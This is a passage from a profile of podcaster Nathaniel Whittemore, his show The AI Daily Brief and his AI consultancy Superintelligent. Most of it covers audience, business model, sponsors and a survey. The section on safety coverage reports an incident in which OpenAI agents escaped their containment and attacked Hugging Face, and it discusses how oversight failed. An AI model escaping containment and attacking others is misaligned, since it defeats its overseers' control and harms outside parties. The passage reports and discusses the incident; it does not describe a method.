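A weekday episode of The AI Daily Brief has a few headlines and one main story, as The Breakdown did. The main story may be a new model, a business deal, a policy dispute or an essay that people in AI are arguing about. Weekend episodes usually skip the headlines and cover a single subject. On Sunday, July 26, 2026, for example, Whittemore went through a guide to choosing AI tools by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, much as he had gone through essays on Long Reads Sunday.

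The show also features guests. In April 2025 Whittemore discussed voice agents, which are AI systems that hold spoken conversations, with two people from the consultancy Fractional AI. That month he also discussed the most successful business uses of AI agents with the strategist Nufar Gaspar.

Episodes of The AI Daily Brief have become longer. In January 2025 a reviewer on Apple Podcasts put them at about 10 minutes, but an episode that July ran to 23 minutes, and those in late July 2026 ran from 20 to 36. For people who can't keep up, Whittemore has added a five-minute weekly summary, "This Week in AI for Ridiculously Busy People", which ran in June 2026. That month the show also ran "Operator's" episodes, which teach listeners to do something with AI. One covered more than 10 kinds of work that are often better presented as a live web page than as a document.

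By the following month the show's newsletter had returned after a break. Whittemore had also launched AI Summer Adventure, a free set of more than 20 projects, from building a first app to setting up a very small business staffed by AI. The AI show teaches its audience to use the technology more than the crypto show did, judging by the crypto show's surviving episode notes.

### Its audience

The size of the show's audience is hard to determine. In May 2024, CoinDesk's conference page called the show the top daily AI news podcast, and in July Every called it "a top-ranked AI podcast on the technology charts", but neither gave an audience figure or a chart position. Speakers usually supply their own conference biographies, so the CoinDesk description probably came from Whittemore or his company.

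The few figures available are the 557 episodes, which show how much he published, and the 630 clips that users of the podcast app Snipd had saved from one episode in October 2026, which show only that some listeners were attentive. One Apple Podcasts reviewer in January 2025, a lawyer with a practice mostly in AI, called the show critical to staying informed. This is some evidence that professionals rely on it, but people who write reviews are not typical listeners.

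### Coverage of safety and policy

Whittemore's description of *The AI Daily Brief* lists "advanced general intelligence, alignment and x-risk" among the show's subjects. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and x-risk (existential risk) here means the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. The description still presented Midjourney and ChatGPT as new tools in September 2026, so he probably wrote it in 2023 and never revised it. His recent episodes are a better guide to what he covers.

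| Date in 2026 | Main subject | Safety or policy in the headlines |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | OpenAI's rogue agents at Hugging Face | None |
| August 28 | New AI features and tools | A proposed body for industry self-regulation stalls |
| August 29 | How to begin coding with AI | No headlines |
| August 31 | Avoiding dependence on one AI provider | Chip restrictions, data center politics, Anthropic and the Pentagon |
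| September 1 | Agents that work with teams of people | A hacking model without guardrails, Anthropic's alignment and security practices |
| September 2 | Whether to upgrade to the model Fable 5.1 | An OpenAI model crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold, concern over opaque model reasoning |

Safety was the main subject of only one episode that week, but safety or government policy came up in the headlines of four of the other five. That balance suits an audience that mostly wants to know which tools to use. A regular listener would hear about most important safety news, though often only for a minute or two.

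The show has covered policy from early on. On June 29, 2023, Whittemore released "The AI Arms Race Heats Up", an episode about restrictions the US government was considering, presumably the tighter limits on selling AI chips to China that were in the news that week. The title presents AI as a contest between countries, a natural approach for someone who had spent years covering trade wars and geopolitics on The Breakdown. By contrast, many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction see such a race as part of the danger.

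Whittemore gave his view of safety most directly in the August 27, 2026 episode "How We Deal With Rogue AI". AI agents from OpenAI had escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Whittemore, who had been following the story since at least July, went through what new investigations had found and why oversight had failed. He argued that effective safeguards have to develop from "observed problems rather than imagined futures."

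There is a good case for this, because rules written for a danger nobody has seen may guard against the wrong thing, and the incident gave engineers actual failures to study and fix. Aviation became safer largely by investigating crashes. But this method works only if people can still learn from the first serious failure. Extinction, a risk his own description mentions, is the clearest exception, because no one would be left to investigate. Imagined futures had also been useful in this case, since safety researchers had warned for years that an AI system might break out of its containment.

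### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A month before that episode, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI, and asked the US government to help build tools for slowing its development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

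Whittemore devoted his July 29 episode to the letter, which had come out the day before. He titled the episode "The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down", which overstates the request. The letter came from individual employees rather than the industry, and they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. His episode notes describe the request correctly, but many people see only the title.

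The show's newsletter covered the letter on July 30, after a discussion of who should have access to powerful AI. As on Long Reads Sunday, much of the material was other people's reactions on X. One critic, Harrison Kinsley, wrote that "Dario", presumably Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, refused to see the danger of concentrating control over access to intelligence. Another mocked the idea that only a select few can be trusted to judge which ideas are dangerous. The newsletter also reported that many who disagreed with the piece under discussion still found it reasonable.

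After presenting other people's opinions, The AI Daily Brief argued that all of them depended on some person or body deciding who gets access, and that nobody had explained who those people would be or why they would be safer or wiser than anyone else. It recommended keeping this in mind when reading the letter. Who decides, and why they should be trusted, is a fair question for anyone who wants the power to pause a technology, and bitcoiners have long asked it about central banks. It applies less well to this letter, which was about the speed of development, not who may use the results. Letting a handful of companies set the pace also leaves the decision to a few people.

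Whittemore argued in *The AI Daily Brief* that the fierce debate over the letter might ultimately be a reason for optimism. In another episode that summer, he said that investors' periodic panics over AI might keep a real bubble from forming. In both cases he treated public worry as a sign that a system is correcting itself. Open argument can expose a bad proposal before a government adopts it, but the signatories complained that the tools for a slowdown do not exist, and a debate can continue for years without anyone building them.

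Whittemore returned to regulation in *The 5 Debates Shaping AI*, an episode of The AI Daily Brief released on October 11, 2026, that revived the format of his most popular episode. He spent about three of its 25 minutes on whether companies or governments should oversee AI, and about 11 on whether AI companies can earn enough to justify their spending and whether ordinary people will pay for the technology.

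## Superintelligent and his present roles

Whittemore also has a business interest in whether AI earns enough to justify its cost, because his company, Superintelligent, sells help with AI to other companies. It has changed its main product twice since 2023. Around the end of 2025, he explained the changes to Erik Roth, a senior partner at McKinsey, in an interview for the consulting firm's *The Committed Innovator*. He said the company has worked throughout on the gap between the value businesses want from AI and the value they are getting.

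### Tutorials, sharing and planning

Superintelligent began in October 2023 as an education platform. Whittemore thought at the time that the main problem was that employees didn't know how to use the new AI tools well enough. Modern CTO's *Uncovering the Ethical Dilemmas of AI with Nathaniel Whittemore, Founder at Superintelligent* describes the company as offering "hundreds of video tutorials" and step-by-step guides. In July 2024 Every described the lessons as useful for both work and fun, so the early product was not only for businesses. The company released a test version in December 2023 and reported more than 1,500 paying subscribers at its public launch in 2024, according to AI Engineer's company profile, *Superintelligent*.

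People who had learned to use a tool through tutorials often still didn't know what to use it for, so the company added a way for teams to share what worked. By the fall of 2024, a number of large teams were using it alongside the lessons. Whittemore believes that most people take up a new technology by copying others. With social networks, he told Roth, a tiny fraction of users discovered the interesting things to do and everyone else followed, so he found it odd to expect every employee to figure out AI alone. He was less sure whether a company should find the employees who will make these discoveries by expecting the whole staff to experiment with building software through AI, or by letting volunteers try and then spreading whatever worked.

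Whittemore soon decided that executives would care most about AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks by themselves. He said planning for agents was not viable until AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That change led to the third product, and Superintelligent became mainly a planning service for large companies. McKinsey's introduction to the interview still describes it as a platform for interactive tutorials.

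Whittemore said that one of his strengths was being willing to "totally upend the apple cart", even after a lot of work on a product. He also knows that, left to himself, he would have built something far ahead of what his customers could use, so he relies on the staff who carry out the company's audits to tell him what customers need now. He tests new ideas by including them in presentations and seeing whether anyone shows interest. He told Roth that demand for planning was strong but that the industry was changing too fast for the company simply to expand. Neither the McKinsey interview nor AI Engineer's company profile names a cofounder, an investor, a client or a price, so there is little outside evidence of how well the business is doing.

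Like Partnered, where Whittemore worked earlier, Superintelligent advises large companies on new technology, but it uses software to conduct the interviews.

### The agent readiness audit

The main planning product is the agent readiness audit. A client first chooses how much of its organization to cover. SeekTool's *Superintelligent*, a directory entry that seems to repeat the company's marketing, lists a benchmarking plan for leadership and an "opportunity mapping" plan for particular departments. Voice agents then interview employees about their work. Human consultants usually have time to interview only a small sample of staff, but Whittemore said that agents can talk to everyone and that Superintelligent can process the answers much faster.

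The system then searches the answers for bottlenecks and for uses of AI that nobody is coordinating. It compares possible projects with a database of how other organizations use AI. The client receives a ranked list of places to use agents, a summary for executives and an action plan. When several divisions go through audits, managers can also see where they are duplicating work. SeekTool's entry also lists a marketplace of tools and partners that can carry out the recommendations.

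Interviewing everyone is an advantage because a consultant often wouldn't meet the people who know where work gets stuck. But employees who suspect that their answers will help automate their jobs have a reason to hold back. An audit designed to find uses for agents is also unlikely to result in a recommendation to wait. According to SeekTool's entry, clients' use of AI rises by an average of 68 percent after an audit, but that figure doesn't show whether they get more value from AI, which is the problem Whittemore set out to solve.

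### The "plateau breaker"

Superintelligent's first audit clients mostly wanted to know where to start. By the time of the McKinsey interview, Whittemore was more often meeting companies that had started and then got stuck. They were typically 12 to 24 months into an AI strategy and perhaps 6 to 12 months into using agents. He called their version of the audit the "plateau breaker".

He kept running into the same obstacles. Some companies' data was not good enough for what they wanted to do. In others, a few departments were far ahead of the rest and no one had an overall strategy. Many companies also wanted to automate work that employees knew how to do but nobody had written down. Whittemore saw some good in this, since problems that clients share are easier to help with.

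Companies usually deal with unwritten knowledge through process mapping, recording each step of a job before automating it. Selling this service would have been a natural next step for Superintelligent, but Whittemore told Roth, "I do not want to do it." Plenty of companies already offered it, and he thought it was extraordinarily short-term. Process mapping is based on the assumption that agents will imitate the way people work, but he expects them to find better ways. He accepted that there would be billions of dollars' worth of mapping to do in the meantime.

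He is betting that the meantime will be short. An agent that develops its own way of handling insurance claims still needs information about which exceptions the law requires and which customers need a phone call, and that information is also in people's heads, so some mapping would probably stay useful even if he is right about agents. The crowded market may be a better reason for a young company to stay out.

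Whittemore also expects the big AI developers to leave room for companies like his. They may see helping businesses use today's models as a waste of their engineers' time if they are racing toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Companies like his could lose that opportunity if the developers change their minds.

### A survey of his audience

In the last quarter of 2025, 1,245 people reported 5,124 examples of AI use to Superintelligent for its AI ROI (return on investment) Benchmarking Study. The study sorted the benefits into eight categories: time savings, increased output, improved quality, new capabilities, better decisions, cost savings, revenue growth and lower risk.

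In December The AI Daily Brief reported that 82 percent of organizations were getting a positive return on AI and that 37 percent described the effect as significant or transformational. Nearly all expected their gains to speed up over the next year, and smaller organizations often reported larger gains. The most common benefit was time savings. TeamDay's *Enterprise AI ROI Study* (2025), a summary of the first results, reports savings of five hours a week for each use.

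Coding, automation and agents also produced strong results, according to AI Engineer. Projects to reduce risk were rare, but participants were unusually likely to rate them transformational. This finding is probably one of the least certain in the study because it rests on fewer examples.

Whittemore treats the results as directional, not representative of all businesses, because the participants volunteered from an audience already interested in AI. This is a serious limitation, since people who follow a daily AI podcast are more likely than most to have found good uses for the technology, and those whose projects failed may not bother with a survey about returns. The participants also graded their own projects. The title of the AI Daily Brief episode, *82% of Companies Are Seeing Positive AI ROI*, omits his caution and presents a result about volunteers as one about companies in general.

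The same bias may affect Superintelligent's clients, because the company uses the examples to match their opportunities with specific tools. A collection of mostly successes is a good source of ideas, but clients can't use it to judge how often an idea fails.

### His advice to businesses

Whittemore told McKinsey that companies would pay more attention to their data in 2026. He said executives already knew that their data needed work but found it hard to put time and money into that instead of a flashy agent demo. He expected more "narrative cloud cover" for the dull work, apparently meaning a popular story that would make it easier to justify. This applied his old idea of a market narrative to a company's internal budget. He also expected more pressure to prove returns, but did not think unclear returns would lead companies to abandon AI.

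In late August 2026, after OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor, Whittemore urged companies on The AI Daily Brief not to depend on a single provider. He recommended planning for open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, and for software that sends each task to a suitable model. In another episode that week, he argued that AI coding was quickly becoming a basic skill for office workers as well as software engineers.

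Whittemore has been more hopeful than alarmed about AI's effect on jobs. In his Modern CTO interview, recorded around the time Apple announced its AI features in June 2024, he cited a Danish company that had moved to a four-day week at full pay because AI had made its staff more productive. Two years later, The AI Daily Brief examined an argument by Anthropic's head of economics that AI was still helping workers instead of replacing them. Whittemore also covered warning signs in the hiring of junior staff, and argued that how executives think about AI could shape its effect on jobs. This is plausible, since an executive who sees AI mainly as a way to cut staff will look for staff to cut. The argument also implies that people who advise executives, including Whittemore, bear some responsibility for that effect.

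### The show as a "funnel"

Whittemore described the podcast and Superintelligent to Roth as "two totally independent companies", but he also called the show "the funnel for Superintelligent". The show brings in potential customers and makes him credible to them.

He said the podcast and Superintelligent help each other. Making the show forces him to review nearly everything that happens in AI, and he learns how businesses use AI from thousands of interviews with executives and other employees. These presumably include interviews that the voice agents conduct. He works on the podcast at fixed times and spends the rest of his time on Superintelligent.

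Whittemore described the show as "wide intelligence" and the company as "applied intelligence". He was increasingly interested in selling information that falls between the two, as the survey does. The show's notes sent listeners to AIDB Intel, a separate website for the survey.

He told Roth that he never had "the journalist tag" because he had always seen himself primarily as a "builder–operator". The description fits his career, since he has advised or worked for companies throughout nearly all of it. But he still chooses and interprets the news for his listeners, so they need to be able to trust his judgment.

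### Who pays for the show

Most of the show's sponsors sell AI products or services to businesses. The table groups those named in episode notes from December 2025 and from July to September 2026.

| Kind of business | Sponsors | What the advertisements offered |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting and technology services | KPMG, Rackspace Technology, Robots & Pencils | Research on skilled AI users, and help building and running AI systems |
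| AI developer | Google | Building apps with its Gemini model |
| Software for developers | Blitzy, Zencoder, Retool, AssemblyAI | Faster coding, security for AI-built apps, and voice technology |
| Assistants and agents for work | Rovo, Hyperagent | AI search and chat, and "always-on" agents |
| Workforce training | Section | Getting a return from spending on AI |
| Specialist AI services | LandfallIP, Scrunch | Help with patents and with customer experience |
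| Investment | Harbor Capital | A way to invest in the AI industry |

Superintelligent advertises there too. In December 2025 its agent readiness audit came at the end of the sponsor list. By August 2026 the notes promoted its course for executives, Executive Agent Leadership, above the sponsors. StationLM's *Superintelligent*, a set of automated podcast summaries, mentions another executive program, Agent OS, and credits the company as co-creator of the free AI Summer Adventure. Superintelligent had moved from tutorials to planning, but it was now teaching again, with courses for executives on agents.

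Some of the show's sponsors compete with Whittemore's company. KPMG advises businesses on AI, and Section promises to change how their employees work. Sponsors' ads also run alongside news about their competitors. For example, a December 2025 episode on GPT-5.2, a new OpenAI model, carried a Google ad for Gemini.

### Selling AI while judging AI news

Whittemore's income depends on businesses taking AI seriously. His sponsors want to reach people who buy AI products, and his company sells audits and courses to people who have decided to use AI. He therefore has a reason to present AI as important, urgent and hard to adopt without help, but little reason to favor one model over another.

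On September 1, 2026, for example, he argued that agents that collaborate with teams were the next major shift in how people use AI at work. The episode's notes also advertised Hyperagent's agents and Superintelligent's course on leading them. Whittemore's enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone with nothing to sell, though he may well be right about agents and presumably chose his business because he believed in them.

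The AI Daily Brief covers bad news about AI. In July 2026 Whittemore discussed complaints that the model Claude Opus 5 was unreliable and tended to stop before finishing its work. On October 23 the show covered "The Most Concerning AI Bubble Signals", including unused chips in warehouses, shaky data center debt and the industry's dependence on revenue from venture-backed start-ups. Harbor Capital had been paying the show to promote investment in AI less than two months earlier, which suggests that Whittemore was not only trying to please advertisers.

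Whittemore told Roth he didn't think any pitch for coverage had ever made it onto the show, because he had usually already heard about anything interesting. If so, publicists have little influence over what he covers, though sponsors or his own company could still have some.

His better defense is that working with businesses gives him "a more applied perspective". Someone who has never seen an AI project stall will have trouble judging a company's claims about a new product, and Whittemore regularly hears about stalled projects. Still, his clients have already chosen to pay for advice on AI, so he hears less from companies that considered AI and decided against it.

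Listeners to The AI Daily Brief can see what Whittemore is selling more clearly than listeners to The Breakdown could see his role at FTX. Superintelligent's advertisements name the company and its products, and his public biographies identify him as its founder and chief executive.

### His roles in late 2026

Whittemore is the founder and chief executive of Superintelligent and the host of The AI Daily Brief. On October 26, 2026, he launched a second podcast, How We Got Here, a weekly show about how the biggest current stories came to be. He made it for subjects with too much backstory to fit into The AI Daily Brief. It is his first new podcast since he left The Breakdown early that year. The weekly schedule gives him more time for research than he had when making two daily shows.
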